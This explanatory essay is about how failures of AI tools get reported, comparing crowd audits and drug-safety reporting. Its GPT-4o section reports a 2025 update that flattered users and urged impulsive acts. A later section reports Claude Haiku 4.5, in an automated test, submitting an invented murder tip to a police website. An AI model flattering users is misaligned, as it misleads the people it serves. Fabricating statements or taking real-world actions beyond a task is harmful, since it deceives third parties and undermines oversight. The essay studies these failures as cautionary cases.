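Suppose a coding assistant has an average of 4.6 stars from 10,000 users, and one programmer posts the request that led it to delete her files, along with the commands it ran. If she lowers her rating from five stars to one, the average falls by 0.0004 stars. But other programmers can read the commands and try the same request on a copy of their own files. If the assistant deletes files for three of the first five who try, they know that the fault is real and which request triggers it, without having to trust her.

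### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Ratings and reports conflicted when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results generally looked good in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. They also looked good in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used ChatGPT.

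Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy, for which OpenAI's release process had no specific test. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it went with the users.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version of ChatGPT flattered people more and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted screenshots of its replies on social media. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

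Users' ratings may have misled OpenAI twice. The company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra signal in training the update, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. It then used the same kind of data to evaluate the update, so a flattering reply that pleased a user could count in the update's favour both times.

The testers' judgment was more accurate than the automated tests and A/B tests. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting those tests over the testers. But the testers' comment that the model felt "slightly off" is closer to a low rating than to a report of a specific failure. OpenAI might have found it harder to dismiss a conversation in which the model praised a terrible plan.

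After the release, OpenAI relied on early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It does not say how much each contributed, so the screenshots may not have been decisive. It has since said that it will block a release over this kind of concern even when A/B tests look good, and may let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.

This failure was easy to catch. The new version reached everyone within two days, so people could compare it with the ChatGPT they had used earlier that week. They noticed the change even though OpenAI had not announced it, expecting it to be subtle. A single screenshot was often enough to show the problem, even to people the flattery had not harmed. If ChatGPT had become more flattering over a year, or only towards a few lonely users, most people would not have seen a sudden change.

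### Users who test a system together

People sometimes investigate a fault together, beyond just posting examples of it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected 15 cases in which ordinary users had found bias or other harmful behaviour in systems such as search engines and translation tools. Typically, someone came across a problem by accident and told others, who suggested explanations and tested them.

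In September 2020, researcher Colin Madland tweeted about the video-call program Zoom, which had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. His screenshot showed the two of them side by side, but Twitter's preview cropped out the colleague and showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped their positions in the picture, and the preview still showed only him.

Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests. One person put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. To check whether his red tie was the reason, a tester swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

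According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before introducing it. For each comparison between two groups, it combined 200 pairs of faces, one from each group, and recorded which face the algorithm selected. It found no racial or gender bias, but a test with 200 pairs has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it can easily miss a small bias.

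After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran a larger test for Twitter, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used photos of celebrities and drew 10,000 pairs for each comparison of two groups, such as Black women and white men, which cut the margin of error to one percentage point. An unbiased algorithm would choose each group 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from 50%, which the table converts into shares.

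| People in the image | Preferred group | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | Women | 58% |
| A white person and a Black person | White people | 54% |
| A white woman and a Black woman | White women | 57% |
| A white man and a Black man | White men | 52% |

The users were right that the algorithm favoured white people, but the preference was much weaker than their examples suggested. If the true share was also 54% for the photos in the original test, a test of 200 pairs had only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant preference.

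Users had also reported that the algorithm chose men over women, but the larger test found the opposite. Others had complained that it cropped pictures to show women's chests or legs. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of women and 100 of men. About three crops in each group missed the head, usually because they centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. No crop centred on a woman's body, but by the rule of three, a rate of up to 3% is still plausible, so the complaints may have described real but uncommon crops.

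The users' examples could all be genuine and still give a false impression of how often the algorithm chose the white person. If 10,000 people each try one picture of a white person and a Black person, even an unbiased algorithm will choose the white person about 5,000 times. People who see that result are more likely to post it than people who see the reverse. Trying the same two photos repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, because it only tests those two photos.

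One user counted the results for 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background and found that the algorithm favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues think contrast may explain why this result differed from theirs, since most of their celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make lighter skin stand out. That explanation is uncertain, and 92 pairs is a small sample. If the explanation is right, both results could be correct, but neither would show how the algorithm treated the pictures people usually posted.

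Twitter decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures. It began showing photos of standard proportions in full and gave people an accurate preview before they posted.

Publicity is a poor guide to whether a report is true. In January 2019, a user had pointed out that the same algorithm had cropped off two women's heads but not two men's, and hardly anyone joined in. Shen and colleagues also compare two rating sites, Yelp and Booking.com. Business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints led to almost 700 lawsuits and much publicity, but nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. That bias was easy to prove, but it got little attention, perhaps because guests had no way to talk to each other on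 the site.

Chatbots are harder to investigate this way. Anyone who uploaded Madland's picture to Twitter should have got the same crop, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, by chance or because it has stored different information about each user. A useful report would include the whole conversation, the name of the model and whether its memory was on. Other users could then repeat the question 20 times and count the bad answers.

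### What drug regulators do with reports

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm can report it to the regulator. These reports are called spontaneous because people choose whether to send them, and regulators search them for patterns.

Most drug side effects are never reported to regulators. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of the side effects found in places such as hospitals and general practices went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

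A typical reporting system therefore receives reports of about 6% of the harm that a careful search finds. That share depends on how often people notice harm and how often they report what they notice. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a side effect. Of those 55, 78% said they would have reported one if they had noticed it. Only about half of those who had reported at least once said they always did. The true share may be lower, because they were describing their own conduct.

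Some injuries go unreported for reasons other than a failure to notice them. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin come away, is very hard to miss. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* states that only 4% of 674 cases in Canada over six years reached the national reporting programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian hospital reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. When reporting rates vary this much, no single correction can convert a number of reports into a number of injuries.

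Regulators can partly avoid this problem by comparing reports with each other. The proportional reporting ratio, which Stephen Evans and colleagues described in 2001, is the share of a drug's reports that concern one kind of harm, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

| | Liver damage | Other harm | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

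Liver damage makes up 3% of the reports about the new drug (12/400) and 0.5% of those about other drugs (500/100,000), so the ratio is 6. Evans and colleagues suggested investigating when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the difference is statistically significant.

The calculation doesn't require the number of people who took the drug or the share of harm that gets reported. If doctors watched the new drug more closely and reported twice as much harm of every kind, there would be 24 cases of liver damage among 800 reports, and the ratio would still be 6.

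The ratio can mislead when reporting changes for only one kind of harm. Suppose a newspaper story linking the drug to liver damage doubles the reports of that harm but no others. The ratio rises to almost 12, although the drug is no more dangerous. Or suppose the drug also causes a rash that adds 800 reports. Liver damage then makes up only 1% of the total and the ratio falls to 2, although the risk to the liver is the same. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk.

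The same comparison could work for AI tools. If deleted files account for nine of 150 complaints about one coding assistant, but only 1% of complaints about others, the ratio is again 6. If the reports described the people affected, the comparison could also help find selective failures. Complaints about painkiller advice, for example, might be rare overall but common among users with kidney disease. Those users might just ask about painkillers more often, so an investigator could check by comparing their complaints about one chatbot with their complaints about another. These comparisons would require a shared collection of ordinary complaints, sorted into the same categories for every tool.

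### How people collect reports of AI failures

Most AI tools have no reporting system comparable to the one for drugs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms.

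California's law applies to only a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It doesn't require the state to publish the reports. New York's law will be similarly narrow when it takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI.

Most public information therefore comes from databases built on news stories, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these counts severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents.

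Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI failures these databases capture, as Hazell and Shakir did for medicines, but one comparison suggests it is tiny. Researchers labelled 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single month, and about 720 showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs. That is twice the number of incidents the AI Index counted for all AI systems in 2025. The comparison is rough because the labels were imperfect and the databases mostly record more dramatic events, but the 720 conversations came from only one company's chatbot.

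The databases also over-represent some kinds of failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that they contain too many incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every report came from a third party, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone bringing a lawsuit, and none included the child's own account. Sudden and alarming events were more likely to appear than gradual harms, such as a child becoming dependent on a chatbot.

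A rising number of incidents doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Index's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and reported the same share of incidents, incidents per use fell by about 22%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no answer when the evidence is too weak.

The number of reported failures depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by users in the United States. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

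### Misleading and missing reports

A screenshot can leave out whatever the user typed earlier, so someone can tell a chatbot to say something shocking and then post only the reply. Sharing the whole conversation makes this harder, but people who have confided in a chatbot about their health or marriage have good reason not to share it.

True reports can also frighten people too much, because they describe a failure but not how often the tool worked. In 2006, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying. Someone who gives up a chatbot after reading about its worst medical advice may similarly turn to a worse source, or ask nobody.

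People can't report harm they don't connect to its cause. In 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to blame the tablets. The trial revealed the danger by comparing people who took Vioxx with people who took a placebo. Likewise, a man who never makes up with his sister is unlikely to blame the chatbot that took his side, because many quarrels end that way without a chatbot.

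Harm to people who never used the tool is even harder to report. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

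The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only from Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing a local television station, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, after 72 days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic messaged the police on October 7, nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

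Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That was partly luck, because a spam filter stopped the tip. But the filter also made it less likely that anyone outside the company would notice.

This was an internal test, so no customer could have rated the model's work or complained about it. If the tip had reached a detective, he might have wasted days looking for a witness who didn't exist. Even then, he would probably have suspected a human prankster, because nothing in its wording suggested that an AI model had written it.
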